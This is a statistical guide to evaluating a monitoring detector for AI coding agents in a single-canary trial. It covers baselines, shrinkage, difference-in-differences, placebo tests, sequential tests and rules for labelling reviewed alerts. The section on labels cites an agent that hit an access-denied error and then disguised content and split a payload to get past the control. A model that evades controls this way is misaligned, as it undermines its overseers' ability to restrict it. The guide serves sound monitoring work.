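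Researchers compared three ways to set the threshold that triggers an alarm: one for all computers, one for each computer, and one for each of eight groups sorted from light to heavy use. They set the thresholds on one week's data and tested them on the next week's. With thresholds at the 99th percentile, the shared threshold produced 1,594 false alarms a week, individual ones 892 and group ones 482. When the researchers instead chose thresholds by weighing false alarms against missed attacks, the shared threshold produced 3,536, individual ones 1,194 and group ones 2,328. Individual thresholds produced fewer false alarms than the shared one with both methods, but group thresholds produced fewer than individual ones only with the first.

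A shared threshold also missed more attacks, because heavy users pushed it far above a light user's normal activity. When the researchers added simulated attack traffic of more than 100 connections per window, about 70% of computers with the shared threshold raised an alarm, compared with over 90% of those with individual thresholds. The advantage was less clear with traffic from a real piece of malware. Individual thresholds kept false alarms near 1% on most computers, but detection rates mostly ranged from 30% to 70%. The shared threshold detected about half of the attack on most computers, but its false alarm rates differed by orders of magnitude from one computer to another.

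These were Windows XP machines in 2007, but later work supports the same conclusion. *Monitoring Security of Enterprise Hosts via DNS Data Analysis* (2022) describes three infected computers that looked up domain names that don't exist. Two peaked at 500 and 600 failed lookups per second and the third at 70, so a threshold based on the first two would have missed the third. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), Canale's detectors for a simulated company missed bulk data theft that was visible in only one log until he added a separate baseline for each account, database table and hour. The new baselines caught 29 of 39 such thefts.

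When Xiao and colleagues trained five detectors on one computer's normal behaviour and ran them on another computer, the average AUC fell from 0.87 to 0.60. They tried only one pair of machines, and the pair was poorly matched, since they trained on a real employee's busy computer and tested on a nearly idle one. Fault detectors for data centres have the same problem. According to *Seeing is believing* (2025), they usually need a healthy baseline for each system, and a single baseline for all systems isn't feasible where the hardware varies.

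The safety classifier should use the same threshold on the canary as on every other machine, but the expected number of alerts should be specific to each machine. Barman's alarms went off when activity was unusual for a machine, whereas the example detector judges whether an action is harmful, and copying a secret to an outside address is harmful on any workstation.

### When one machine's history is too short

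The strongest objection to individual baselines is that they are noisy. A machine with a true rate of 1 alert per 1,000 actions will average 8 alerts in 20 working days, but it could easily produce 3 or 14 by chance. Barman and colleagues had far more data per computer, and still found that a threshold that gave 1% false alarms in one week often gave a different rate in the next.

Individual baselines can also be hard to maintain. *Setting the threshold for high throughput detectors* (2017) describes a network with two models for each internal address, about 2,500 in all, and concludes that nobody could tune them by hand. This matters less for the example trial because the team will only read one canary's record and run the same replay script on the others, not maintain 50 sets of detector settings.

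A good response to the noise is shrinkage, which moves the machine's own rate towards the fleet average by an amount that depends on how much data the machine has. The actuary Hans Bühlmann described a standard version in 1967 for setting insurance premiums. If *r* is the canary's own rate, *m* the fleet average and *n* the number of actions behind *r*, the shrunk estimate is:

*w* × *r* + (1 − *w*) × *m*, where *w* = *n* / (*n* + *C*)

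*C* is the number of actions at which the canary's history and the fleet average should get equal weight. The more alike the machines are, the larger *C* should be. For rare events such as alerts, a reasonable choice is the fleet average divided by the variance of the machines' true rates.

Suppose replay over all 50 workstations gives an average of 2 alerts per 1,000 actions, with a standard deviation of 1.12 per 1,000 between machines. Some of that spread is luck. A machine with a true rate of 2 per 1,000 would average 16 alerts in 8,000 actions, with a standard deviation of 4 alerts, or 0.5 per 1,000. Subtracting the variances (1.12² − 0.5² ≈ 1) leaves a true standard deviation of about 1 per 1,000. The rest is arithmetic:

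- *C* = 0.002 / 0.001² = 2,000 actions
- *w* = 8,000 / (8,000 + 2,000) = 0.8
- Shrunk rate = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 alerts per 1,000 actions

The team should therefore expect about 9.6 alerts in the next 8,000 actions, not 8. If it had recorded only five days, with 2 alerts in 2,000 actions, *w* would be 0.5 and the estimate 1.5 per 1,000. If the machines' true rates had a standard deviation of only 0.25 per 1,000, the estimate from the full 20 days would be 1.8 per 1,000, because the canary's low alert rate would be mostly due to chance. This is regression to the mean again, but here the team allows for it in advance.

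Shrinkage also avoids treating a count of zero as a rate of zero. Williams and colleagues handled zero counts by adding half an event to each count and one to each total. With no alerts in 500 web requests, their formula gives 0.5/501, or about 1 per 1,000. That figure is a useful placeholder when calculating ratios, but it is a guess based on almost no data.

If the canary differs from the fleet for a known reason, the team should shrink the canary's baseline estimate towards the average of similar machines rather than the fleet average. For example, if the canary is one of six machines used for database work, the team should use the average of those six. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026) takes a similar approach, tracking each user's usual rates and comparing users with others in the same role.

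### Misuse that is already there

A baseline shows what is usual on a machine, which may include things that should not be happening. Xiao and colleagues investigated a computer where an attacker had been stealing information since before any detector was installed. They trained five detectors on four days of its logs, which included the attack, and tested them on another day. Four did little better than chance, or worse. The fifth still found most of the malicious processes, because these were rare compared with normal work.

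How much contaminated training data harms a detector depends heavily on the detector's type. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, took data from a water-treatment testbed and added attack records to the supposedly normal training data of 11 detectors, at rates from 1% to 10%. Detectors that compare each record with its nearest neighbours suffered most, while several others stayed fairly stable. Good results on clean data did not predict which detectors would stay stable. *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) recommends cleaning the data before training, and warns that enlarging a contaminated dataset with artificial examples can spread the contamination.

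People reading the canary's baseline can mistake an attack for normal activity, even though the example detector is frozen and can't learn that mistake from the baseline. If 3 of the 8 replayed alerts were real credential leaks, a live period with another 8 alerts would look normal. A reviewer should read all 8 before switch-on and deal with any real problem immediately. The team would then record both the total of 8 alerts and the 5 false ones, because only the false alerts should continue at the same rate once the leaks have stopped. The team should also remove its own test events from the baseline, since test data contaminated Wu's records.

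### Drift, updates and new projects

Constantly updating the baseline can hide a slow change. A common method is the exponentially weighted moving average, which mixes the old baseline with each day's figure to get the new one. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* uses it for each user's activity. Suppose the canary's agent makes 20 web requests a day, the number rises by one every day, and the team wants a warning when it is more than 10 above the baseline. With a frozen baseline, the team gets the warning on day 11. If the baseline moves 20% of the way towards each new figure, the gap never exceeds 5. After 40 days the agent makes 60 requests a day, three times as many as at the start, and the team has had no warning.

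An attacker could exploit a moving baseline by increasing activity gradually. A detector that leaked memory could cause a similar problem by accident. If it made the workstation a little slower each day, the baseline would shift too and hide the slowdown.

A frozen baseline has the opposite weakness, because normal work changes too. Xiao and colleagues trained their detectors on one day's logs from a computer where unfamiliar processes appeared daily, then ran them for the following week, when no attack took place. Three of the five had false positive rates above 23%. Some of the false positives came from new activities, such as downloading many images during an online meeting, and others from familiar activities with new file names or addresses. For two of the detectors, about half came from activities that appeared only rarely in the training data. A single day is clearly too short. A longer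 baseline would help with the rare activities, but not with work that the developer had never done before.

Software updates can change the figures even when the work stays the same. In the same study, counting network connections by destination address alone gave 4,463 items, and including the port number gave 24,623. If an update to the monitoring software added port numbers halfway through the trial, the agent would appear to contact more than five times as many destinations. The passive machines help identify such changes. If the counts jump on all 50 workstations on the day of an update, the detector is not the cause.

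### When to freeze and when to start again

The team should freeze all three baselines on the evening before switch-on and save a read-only copy that lists the dates, software versions and any excluded days. It shouldn't update the baselines during the 20 live days. Above all, it shouldn't record a new baseline because the live data look strange, since the detector may be causing the strangeness. A change that the team can identify without looking at the alerts is a good reason to start again.

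| What changed | Machine health | Activity | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector version or threshold | Keep | Keep | Replay the old telemetry with the new version |
| Coding agent or telemetry fields | Record again | Record again | Record and replay again |
| Hardware or operating system | Record again | Keep, after checking a few days | Keep, if the detector's input is the same |
| User or main project | Record again | Record again | Record and replay again |

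Recording machine health again requires turning the detector off, because otherwise the baseline used to judge the detector would include the delays it causes. If the machine has a new user, this takes another 20 working days, so it may be quicker to switch to one of the 49 passive machines, whose baselines are already complete.

A new threshold takes much less work to handle than a new detector version. If the team has saved the scores, it can count in a few minutes how many exceed the new threshold. To test a new detector version, the team needs the original text of the prompts and commands, which it had planned to delete after the first replay. It should therefore settle on a version before the deletion date, or get approval in advance to keep the text longer.

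## Comparing live telemetry with the baseline

The simplest way to use the frozen baseline is to compare it with the canary's live period. Suppose the team counts failed actions, meaning those that still end in an error after any retries. The canary had 48 in its 8,000 baseline actions and 72 in its 8,000 live ones, so the rate rose from 6.0 to 9.0 per 1,000. An ordinary significance test gives a p-value of about 0.04, meaning that a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time if the true rate had stayed the same. The team might therefore conclude that the detector is causing failures.

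A low p-value here only suggests that the rate changed and doesn't show why. Google calls before-and-after evaluation risky because time is one of the biggest sources of change in any metric. The team has matched the weekdays in the two periods, but many other things can change over eight weeks. A faulty package server or a release deadline would raise the number of failures with or without the detector, and in a before-and-after comparison the whole increase would appear to come from the detector.

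Metrics that cover a longer period than the trial cause a similar error. In Google's example, an unrelated event causes errors shortly before a 30-minute canary starts, and the canary fails because its errors-per-hour figure includes them. In the example canary, most of a dashboard's seven-day rolling average would still come from the baseline on the second live day. The team should calculate live figures from live days only.

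### Subtracting the change on the passive machines

The 49 passive machines had the same eight weeks but no detector. If their failure rate rose from 6.2 to 8.4 per 1,000, then something was causing failures across the fleet, and it probably affected the canary too. The difference-in-differences method subtracts the passive machines' change from the canary's:

Effect = (canary live − canary baseline) − (passive live − passive baseline)

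Effect = (9.0 − 6.0) − (8.4 − 6.2) = 3.0 − 2.2 = 0.8

| Failed actions per 1,000 | Baseline | Live | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 6.0 | 9.0 | +3.0 |
| Passive machines | 6.2 | 8.4 | +2.2 |
| Gap between them | −0.2 | +0.6 | +0.8 |

The detector's estimated effect is therefore 0.8 failures per 1,000 actions, not 3.0, which is about 6 extra failures over the live period instead of 24. Those 6 could easily be due to chance, because the difference between counts of 48 and 72 has a standard deviation of about 11 failures, or 1.4 per 1,000 actions.

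Subtraction works only if the detector doesn't affect the passive machines. Google warns that a canary and its control group often share infrastructure, so a bad canary can harm both. If the detector's uploads overloaded a server that all 50 workstations use, failures would rise on all of them and subtraction would hide the increase. Google therefore recommends also checking absolute measures, such as a failure rate that the service must never exceed.

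The installation itself can also create a difference. *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*, by Dauginis and Chen, describes how CloudKitchens, a company that processes food orders, tests new releases by comparing each canary with freshly started copies of the old version instead of copies that have been running for days. Start-up effects such as unusual memory use then appear on both sides. If installing the detector requires a restart, the team should restart the passive machines the same evening.

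### Would the machines have moved in parallel?

The calculation assumes that without the detector, the canary's failure rate would have changed by the same amount as the passive machines' average. Statisticians call this the parallel trends assumption. Nobody can test it directly, because nobody can observe what the canary would have done without the detector. But the team can look at whether the canary and the passive machines moved together during the baseline, when none of them had it:

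| Baseline week | Canary | Passive machines | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 6.0 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 6.5 | 6.3 | +0.2 |
| 3 | 5.5 | 6.1 | −0.6 |
| 4 | 6.5 | 6.4 | +0.1 |

Here the gap changes by as much as 0.8 from one week to the next, but it doesn't drift steadily in one direction. A steady drift would be a serious problem. If the gap had instead been −0.8, −0.4, 0 and +0.4, its average would still be −0.2. If it then kept growing by 0.4 a week, it would average 1.4 over the four live weeks, and the team would calculate an effect of 1.6 for a detector that did nothing.

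According to *Using causal diagrams to assess parallel trends in difference-in-differences studies* (2025), parallel trends before a change are neither necessary nor sufficient for parallel trends afterwards. For example, the gap could be steady during the baseline and then shift because the canary's developer starts a difficult new project on the day of the switch-on. *Sensitivity Analysis for Treatment Effects in Difference-in-Differences Models using Riesz Representation* (2025) treats tests of baseline trends as a plausibility check, and points out that a gap that drifted during the baseline may stop drifting later.

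Before looking at the results, the team should decide how much movement it will tolerate. *Valid Inference when Testing Violations of Parallel Trends for Difference-in-Differences* (2025) proposes assuming that later violations are no worse than earlier ones if the earlier ones are below a level set in advance. Earlier violations above that level undermine the reason for expecting parallel trends at all. With a limit of 1.0 per 1,000 for weekly movements in the gap, the example baseline would pass. However, each weekly figure for the canary comes from only 11 or 13 failures, so the check could easily miss a moderate drift.

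Before switch-on, the team should also decide whether "the same change" means the same amount or the same percentage. The passive machines' rate rose by 2.2 failures per 1,000, or 35%. Adding 2.2 to the canary's baseline gives an expected rate of 8.2, and adding 35% gives 8.1, so the choice hardly matters here. But if the canary had started at only 2.0, the expected rate would be 4.2 by the first method and 2.7 by the second. A live rate of 3.5 would then look like an improvement by the first method and a deterioration by the second. Percentages are usually more sensible for a shared cause like a faulty server, which tends to affect the machines that use it most.

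### Ranking the canary among all the machines

An estimate of 0.8 means little until the team knows how often a difference that large would occur by chance. The usual methods for estimating this fail badly with a single canary. Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025), in *Inference with few treated units*, simulated experiments in which one unit received a treatment, 100 did not, and the treatment had no effect. A standard t-test at the 5% level should have found a false effect in 5% of the experiments, but it found one in 84%. The test estimates how much treated units vary from the treated units alone, so with only one, its estimate is zero. With five treated units, the false alarm rate was still 15%.

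Conley and Taber (2011), in *Inference with "Difference in Differences" with a Small Number of Policy Changes*, developed a solution for cases such as a law that only a few states adopt. They use the many groups that did not change their policy to estimate how much results vary by chance. In its simplest form, which researchers often call a placebo test, the example team would do the following:

1. For each of the 50 machines, subtract the baseline failure rate from the live one.
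2. Rank the 50 changes from the largest increase to the largest decrease.
3. Divide the canary's rank by 50 to get a one-sided p-value.

The passive machines had no detector, so their changes show what can happen without one. If 14 of them had increases above 3.0, the canary would rank 15th and the p-value would be 15/50, or 0.30, which is no reason to think the detector causes failures.

The number of machines limits how strong the evidence can be. If the canary had the largest increase among the 50 machines, the p-value would be 1/50, or 0.02. In a fleet of 10 it would be 0.10, so the test could not reach the 5% level even if the detector ruined every action. A longer trial wouldn't change this. Alvarez and colleagues recommend at least 20 untreated units for a test at the 5% level.

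With 50 machines the test can produce a p-value below 0.05, but it will still miss moderate harm, so a p-value of 0.30 doesn't show that the detector is harmless. Suppose the machines' changes in failure rate have a standard deviation of 1.5 per 1,000 actions. The canary has to rank first or second for a p-value below 0.05, and the second-largest change among the 49 passive machines would typically be about 2.8 above the average. The detector would therefore have to cause about 2.8 extra failures per 1,000 actions, nearly half the baseline rate, to have a 50% chance of being noticed.

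A major advantage of the placebo test is that it reduces each machine's 40 days to a single number. If bad days tend to follow bad days, this affects the passive machines' changes as well as the canary's, so the ranking already accounts for it. But the test assumes that the canary's change is no more variable than the other machines' changes. Alvarez and colleagues describe how this assumption fails when states differ in size. Small states have noisier averages, so the test finds too many effects when the treated state is small. Similarly, a canary whose agent took 100 actions a day would have about twice as much chance variation in its failure rate as a machine whose agent took 400, so it would often rank near the top or bottom by chance.

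If the team picked the canary at random from the qualifying machines, as it should have, the ranking is fair on average, but it can still mislead when the chosen machine is unusually quiet. The easiest remedy is to rank the canary only among machines with similar activity, though a smaller group makes the smallest possible p-value larger. Some statistical tests, including those in *Inference with a single treated cluster* (2020) and *Cluster-robust inference with a single treated cluster using the t-test* (2025), allow the treated unit to be more variable than the rest, but the analyst has to specify how much more. Alvarez and colleagues suggest calculating how variable the unit would have to be before the result stopped being significant. If it would only have to be slightly more variable than the others, the result is weak.

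### Ranking the switch-on among earlier days

A team with few machines can use their history instead. *Using Pre-Trends for Inference in Difference-in-Differences* (de Chaisemartin, 2026) compares the change in the gap between treated and untreated groups when treatment starts with earlier changes in that gap. The team would measure how much the gap between the canary and the passive machines changed from each baseline day to the next, then check whether the change on the day of the switch-on was unusually large. This method doesn't require parallel trends, so the canary can drift away from the other machines as long as the typical size of the daily changes in the gap stays the same.

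Twenty baseline days give 19 such movements. If the movement at switch-on is larger than all of them, it ranks first of 20, giving a p-value of 0.05. That is better than the 0.10 from ranking 10 machines, but the method is reliable only with a long history, and 20 days is short. It also works poorly for rare events. The example canary has two or three failures a day, so many days would tie, whereas de Chaisemartin assumes a quantity that varies continuously, such as the average time per tool call. Because the method tests for a jump on the first day, it would also miss a detector that leaked memory and gradually slowed the machine.

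As Alvarez and colleagues explain, comparing across units (here, machines) allows any pattern over time but requires the units to be similarly variable. If the units differ, comparing across time (here, days) still works, provided behaviour is stable and there are many earlier periods. The example team has 49 passive machines and only 20 baseline days, so it should rely mainly on ranking the machines.

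### Comparing alert counts

The passive machines have no live alerts, so the team has to compare the canary's live alerts with its replayed baseline. The frozen detector flagged 8 of the 8,000 baseline actions. Suppose it flags 6 of the first 2,000 live actions, which is three times the baseline rate.

To find out how surprising this is, the team can start from the total of 14 alerts. The live week contains 2,000 of the 10,000 actions, so if the alert rate hasn't changed, each alert has a 20% chance of falling in the live week. The probability that 6 or more of the 14 do so is:

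P(*X* ≥ 6) ≈ 0.044, where *X* follows a binomial distribution with *n* = 14 and *p* = 0.2

The 8 baseline alerts are themselves partly luck, so treating the baseline rate as exactly 1 per 1,000 exaggerates the evidence. It gives a p-value of 0.017 for seeing 6 or more alerts when 2 are expected. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for comparing two proportions, gives almost the same result as the binomial calculation. CloudKitchens originally used a different test for all its metrics, but Dauginis and Chen report that adding Fisher's test worked much better for small data sets and was easier to understand for proportions.

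The result of 0.044 still has the weakness of any before-and-after comparison, since the developer may have had a riskier week. Replay scoring can help the team check for this. They can run the frozen detector over the passive machines' telemetry from the same week and compare the alert rate with those machines' replayed baseline. If the rate rose from 2 to 4 per 1,000, the work probably became riskier across the fleet, and some of the canary's increase was not caused by running the detector live.

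### Bursts of alerts and runs of bad days

The binomial calculation also assumes that alerts occur independently, but they often don't. An agent that fails to read a protected file may try three more times, and each attempt can raise an alert. Independent alerts at a constant rate follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance of the count equals its average. Bursts of related alerts make the variance larger than the average, which statisticians call overdispersion.

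If every incident produced exactly three alerts, the variance would be three times the Poisson value. The 6 live alerts would then be only two incidents, and two incidents in a week are much less surprising than six. To adjust the test, the team can calculate how many standard deviations the live count is from its expected value. If the rate is unchanged, 2.8 of the 14 alerts should fall in the live week, with a standard deviation of 1.5, so 6 alerts is 2.14 standard deviations above the expected count. Tripling the variance multiplies the standard deviation by √3, which reduces the distance to 1.23 standard deviations. The one-sided p-value is then about 0.11, or 0.15 with a more careful approximation, so the evidence of a change becomes fairly weak.

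The canary's 8 baseline alerts are too few to estimate how much alerts cluster in time. The team can instead use the replay over all 50 machines, dividing the variance of each machine's daily alert counts by their mean and then averaging these ratios across machines. An average near 1 suggests that alerts occur independently. The team should then repeat the calculation with weekly totals. If the weekly ratio is clearly higher than the daily one, busy days tend to follow each other, perhaps because a developer spends a week on the same risky task.

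The same thing happens with delays and failures, where statisticians call it serial correlation. If each day's failure rate has a correlation of *ρ* with the previous day's, and the correlation fades steadily over longer gaps, then *n* days contain roughly as much information about the average as this number of independent days:

*n* × (1 − *ρ*) / (1 + *ρ*)

If the correlation between consecutive days is 0.5, 20 days of telemetry give about as precise an average as 7 independent days would. A test that treats the 20 days as independent would greatly underestimate the uncertainty.

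The team can reduce the problem by counting incidents instead of alerts, for example by merging alerts that have the same cause and come from the same agent session. The merging rule must be the same in both periods. If the reviewer merges alerts in the live period but the replay script doesn't merge them in the baseline, the alert rate will appear to fall. Correlation within sessions matters even more when predicting alerts for the whole fleet.

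Even if alerts are independent, rare events provide limited evidence. If the baseline has 8 alerts in 8,000 actions, the full live period would need at least 18 in 8,000 for a one-sided p-value below 0.05. If the variance were three times the Poisson value, it would need about 25. Comparing counts alone would probably miss a detector that raised 50% more alerts on live data than in replay. Replaying the live period and checking whether the same actions raise alerts, as the team did for the first week, is a much more sensitive test for such a fault.

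### What Kayenta's test does

Software companies have tools that make these comparisons automatically, and a team may want to reuse one. Kayenta, a well-known example that Netflix has used extensively, is part of Spinnaker, an open-source system for releasing software. Spinnaker's *How canary judgment works* explains Kayenta's default method. In Kayenta, "baseline" means machines that run the old version at the same time as the canary. In the example fleet, these would be the passive machines.

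For each metric, Kayenta collects readings from the canary and the baseline and applies the Mann-Whitney U test. The test compares every canary reading with every baseline reading and counts how often the canary's is higher, which should be about half the time if the two behave alike. The test uses only the order of the readings, so they don't need to follow a bell curve, and one enormous delay can't dominate the result. This makes it well suited to skewed data such as tool-call times.

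Kayenta then estimates the typical difference between the two sides, with a 98% confidence interval. It ignores the difference unless the whole interval lies outside a band that extends a quarter of the estimated difference on either side of zero. If the canary's tool calls appear to be 40 milliseconds slower, the band runs from −10 to 10 milliseconds, so an interval from 5 to 75 would pass, but one from 15 to 65 would count as a real difference. The difference must also exceed a size the user has set. In one of Spinnaker's examples, the user allows a 20% increase in delay, and a canary with a 23% increase still passes because its readings are too noisy. Finally, Kayenta combines the results into a score from 0 to 100, and a serious failure on any metric marked "critical" reduces the score to 0.

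Kayenta can replace missing readings with zeros, which could be dangerous in a detector trial. The setting makes sense for error counts, since no record usually means no error. But if neither the test machine nor the baseline sends any data, Kayenta compares two identical rows of zeros and passes the metric, even if the user has specified that the metric must have data. A broken error log would then look the same as a run with no errors.

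### One machine is not 9,600 machines

The Mann-Whitney test assumes independent readings, but the canary's readings all come from one workstation, where a slow minute is usually followed by another. If the team records the average tool-call time every minute for 20 eight-hour days, it has 9,600 readings. With a correlation of 0.99 between successive minutes, these are equivalent to about 48 independent readings by the formula above.

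The number of independent readings strongly affects how large a difference must be to count as significant. With 9,600 independent readings on each side and a 98% confidence level, the difference is not significant if the canary reading is higher 50.5% of the time, but it is significant at 51%. With 48 readings on each side, the figure would have to be about 64%. Treating all the minutes as independent would therefore produce a significant result for almost any two workstations, with or without a detector.

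Even after the team corrects for serial correlation, a difference between two machines may have a cause other than the detector, such as an older disk. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) describes canary tests for video streaming in which the unit of the experiment is the device rather than the individual reading. Streaming companies can assign the new version to many randomly selected users, so differences between devices average out. The example team has the detector on only one device, so it should get its p-values from the placebo test, which treats each machine as one observation. It can still use Kayenta to collect metrics and flag large differences.

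### Why looking every day causes false alarms

A team running a canary will naturally check the results every day. If it performs a significance test each time and stops at the first p-value below 0.05, the chance of a false alarm over the whole trial will be much higher than 5%. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe analysed this problem in 1969. *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation* gives the following false alarm rates for a test at the 5% level when nothing has changed:

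| Number of looks | Measurements such as delays | Yes-or-no outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 19.4% | 5.5% |
| 20 | 24.8% | 10.7% |
| 50 | 32.0% | 17.1% |
| 100 | 37.4% | 22.7% |

Checking the data once on each of the 20 live days would therefore raise the false alarm rate for delays to about 25%. Twenty independent tests would raise it to 64%, but each check here includes all the data from earlier checks, so the results tend to agree. The rates are lower for yes-or-no outcomes and counts of rare alerts because small counts can take only a few values, and often none of them gives a p-value just under 0.05.

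Continuous checking produces even more false alarms. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes 100 simulated canary tests at Netflix in which the two sides were identical. The Mann-Whitney test, applied after every new pair of readings up to 5,000 pairs, raised a false alarm in 57 of the 100 tests. In practice, Netflix's developers had been running Kayenta's tests repeatedly during a canary in the hope of catching faults early.

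Checking many metrics also makes false alarms more likely. If the team tests 12 unrelated metrics at the 5% level, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm even if it looks only once. Google suggests using no more than about a dozen metrics, chosen for how well they indicate problems that users would notice. Its automated service, which Davidovič and Beyer describe, fails a canary if any single check fails. To limit false alarms, the service learns which checks usually fail for a given program and ignores those failures. The example team has no record of earlier canaries, so it should name one or two main metrics in advance and treat surprises in the others as reasons to investigate.

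The simplest way to handle repeated looks is to plan them and use a stricter threshold. According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, McPherson calculated that a threshold of 1.07% at each of ten looks keeps the overall false alarm rate at 5%. He also stressed that researchers should write down the number and timing of the looks beforehand. With such a plan, the example team could look every second day, but it couldn't add a look just because day 7 seemed worrying.

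### Sequential tests

A sequential test lets the team check the results at any time without raising the false alarm rate above the chosen limit. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (Lindon and Malek, 2020) develops one for counts of events such as software errors. The test uses only whether each new event comes from the live telemetry or the baseline.

Suppose the team compares the canary with one passive machine that had the same failure rate in the baseline. If the detector has no effect, each new failure is equally likely to come from either machine. After *n* failures, *s* of them on the canary, the test calculates how well the data fit an unequal split compared with an equal one. If all possible splits are equally plausible beforehand, the odds are:

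Odds = 2<sup>*n*</sup> / [(*n* + 1) × C(*n*, *s*)]

C(*n*, *s*) is the number of ways to choose *s* items from *n*. If 15 of the first 20 failures are on the canary, the odds are about 3 to 1 in favour of a difference. If 17 are, the odds are about 44 to 1. If the team declares a difference as soon as the odds reach 20 to 1, its chance of a false alarm is at most 1 in 20, however often it checks. This is because the expected value of the odds stays at 1 when there is no real difference. A quantity that starts at 1, never becomes negative and doesn't grow on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20.

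Because of this freedom, the test needs stronger evidence. If the team ran an ordinary two-sided test once, after 20 failures, a split of 15 to 5 would give a p-value of 0.04, and they would declare a difference. With the sequential test, they would need a split of at least 17 to 3.

Looking only at which machine each failure comes from also removes the effect of changes that affect both machines. If a faulty server triples the failure rate on both, failures arrive faster but are still equally likely to come from either machine. Lindon and Malek assume that such a change multiplies both rates by the same factor, which is the percentage version of the parallel trends assumption. This doesn't work if the team compares the live canary with its own earlier baseline, because the two periods don't run at the same time. The test is therefore suitable for failures but not for comparing live alerts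 with replayed ones.

For delays, Netflix uses a different sequential test, which can also detect a change that affects only the longest delays. Lindon and colleagues put a confidence band around the whole distribution of readings on each side, wide enough to stay valid throughout the trial. The test reports a difference when the two bands separate at any point. This method raised no false alarms in the same 100 simulations in which the Mann-Whitney test raised 57.

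In one real canary at Netflix, a change to the app made videos slower to start, and the test detected the problem after about 65 seconds with a threshold of 1%. The median delay had risen by between 11 and 255 milliseconds. In another, a bug prevented playback on several kinds of device, and the test detected the fall in successful starts after about 11 seconds. Netflix's older method would have taken 30 minutes or more in both cases.

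The example team can't expect results nearly that fast. Netflix receives a huge number of readings per second from randomly assigned users, while the example canary produces 400 actions a day. For 8,000 independent readings, the formula that Lindon and colleagues use gives a band of about 3.1 percentage points on either side of the measured distribution, compared with 1.5 for a test that the team runs only once. So if 95% of the canary's tool calls took less than 10 seconds, the true figure could be anywhere from about 92% to 98%. Collecting a total of 20 failures from the canary and one passive machine would take about four days, because each machine has only two or three failures a day.

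Sequential tests don't fix the other problems either. A burst of ten failures from one broken script would push the odds up sharply, because the calculation treats them as ten independent events. If the two machines had different failure rates in the baseline, the team would have to replace the equal split with the baseline split, which is uncertain. And if the canary's owner starts a harder project, a sequential test will flag the extra failures as reliably as it would flag failures caused by the detector.

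In the example trial, it would be sensible to run the placebo test once, after day 20, and use its result for the expansion rule. Until then, a daily sequential test on merged failures could warn the team of serious harm. Lindon and colleagues also provide a rule for stopping early when any remaining difference is too small to matter, but the team must first agree on an acceptable margin. Some problems don't need a statistical test. For example, if the coding agent crashes every time the detector starts, the team should switch the detector off on the first day.

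## Judging whether the alerts are right

The number of alerts can be normal even when some of them are wrong, so only a review of the alerts can show whether they are correct. For example, the detector could flag eight actions in both the baseline and the live period, but catch three real credential leaks in the baseline, then miss three similar leaks in the live period and flag three harmless test files instead.

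### Labels for the review

Reviewers need written definitions before they open the first live alert. Otherwise they will decide what counts as correct as they go along, and their standard will probably shift. Four labels cover most cases:

| Label | When to use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | The action broke a written rule, and nobody with authority had approved it | An agent posts a live password to a public site |
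| Authorised | The alert describes the behaviour correctly, but someone with authority had approved it | A security tester's agent runs a sample attack |
| False | The action was harmless | An agent edits a test file that contains a made-up password |
| Inconclusive | The records are not enough to decide | An agent uploads a file and deletes it, and no copy remains |

How the team counts authorised activity can change the results a lot. At Uber, 34% of alerts were true and another 17% were real but harmless. Precision is 51% if authorised activity counts as a correct alert, 34% if it counts as an error, and 41% if the analysts leave it out. The 51% figure better measures whether the detector recognises risky behaviour, while the 34% figure better measures how often an alert leads to a problem that someone must fix. The team should choose its main measure in advance and publish all the counts.

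Alerts about authorised activity also need a different remedy from false alerts. Li and colleagues concluded from such alerts that the detector needs information about the kind of user it is monitoring. Raising the threshold would be a poor substitute because it would also hide real attacks that look like the testers' work. An alert should count as authorised only if the approval predates the action, because a developer contacted by a reviewer has an obvious reason to say the action was intended.

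The definitions should also cover failed attempts. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, describes an agent that got an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around it. The agent disguised suspicious content and split a payload into small steps so that no single step looked bad, then switched to a method that respected the restriction. One reviewer might label this harmful because the agent tried to evade a control, while another might label it a false alarm because the attempt failed. OpenAI also found that the wording of its prompt had encouraged the behaviour, so reviewers should record the likely cause as well as the label.

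Reviewers can label an alert inconclusive so that they don't have to guess. If the canary's 8 live alerts turn out to be one harmful, one authorised, five false and one inconclusive, the share of harmful alerts is 1 in 8 or 2 in 8, depending on the unresolved case. Having so few alerts creates much more uncertainty than that. A result of 1 in 8 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.3% to 53%, so the canary can give only a very rough estimate of the detector's precision.

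### Two reviewers

If possible, two people should label each alert without seeing each other's answers or the detector's score. A reviewer who knows what the detector decided may be inclined to agree with it, and this was a weakness in the evidence for promoting Nous. The two reviewers can then discuss their disagreements, but the team should keep the original labels, since frequent disagreement usually means the definitions are unclear.

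The canary won't produce enough alerts to practise on, but replay over the whole fleet's baseline produces hundreds. Before switch-on, both reviewers could label the same 50 recorded actions, some flagged and some not. Suppose they both call 4 harmful and 42 harmless, and each calls a different 2 of the other 4 harmful. They agree on 92% of the actions, but much of that agreement could be due to chance. Each reviewer called 12% of the actions harmful, so two people who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree 79% of the time.

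Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this by measuring how much of the possible improvement over chance the reviewers achieved:

κ = (0.92 − 0.79) / (1 − 0.79) ≈ 0.62

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the kappa is 0.62, the reviewers should go through the four disputed actions, rewrite the definitions and label a fresh set. A team with only one reviewer can have that person label the same actions again two weeks later, with the first answers hidden. This shows whether the reviewer is consistent, but not whether somebody else would agree.

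### Why most alerts can be false

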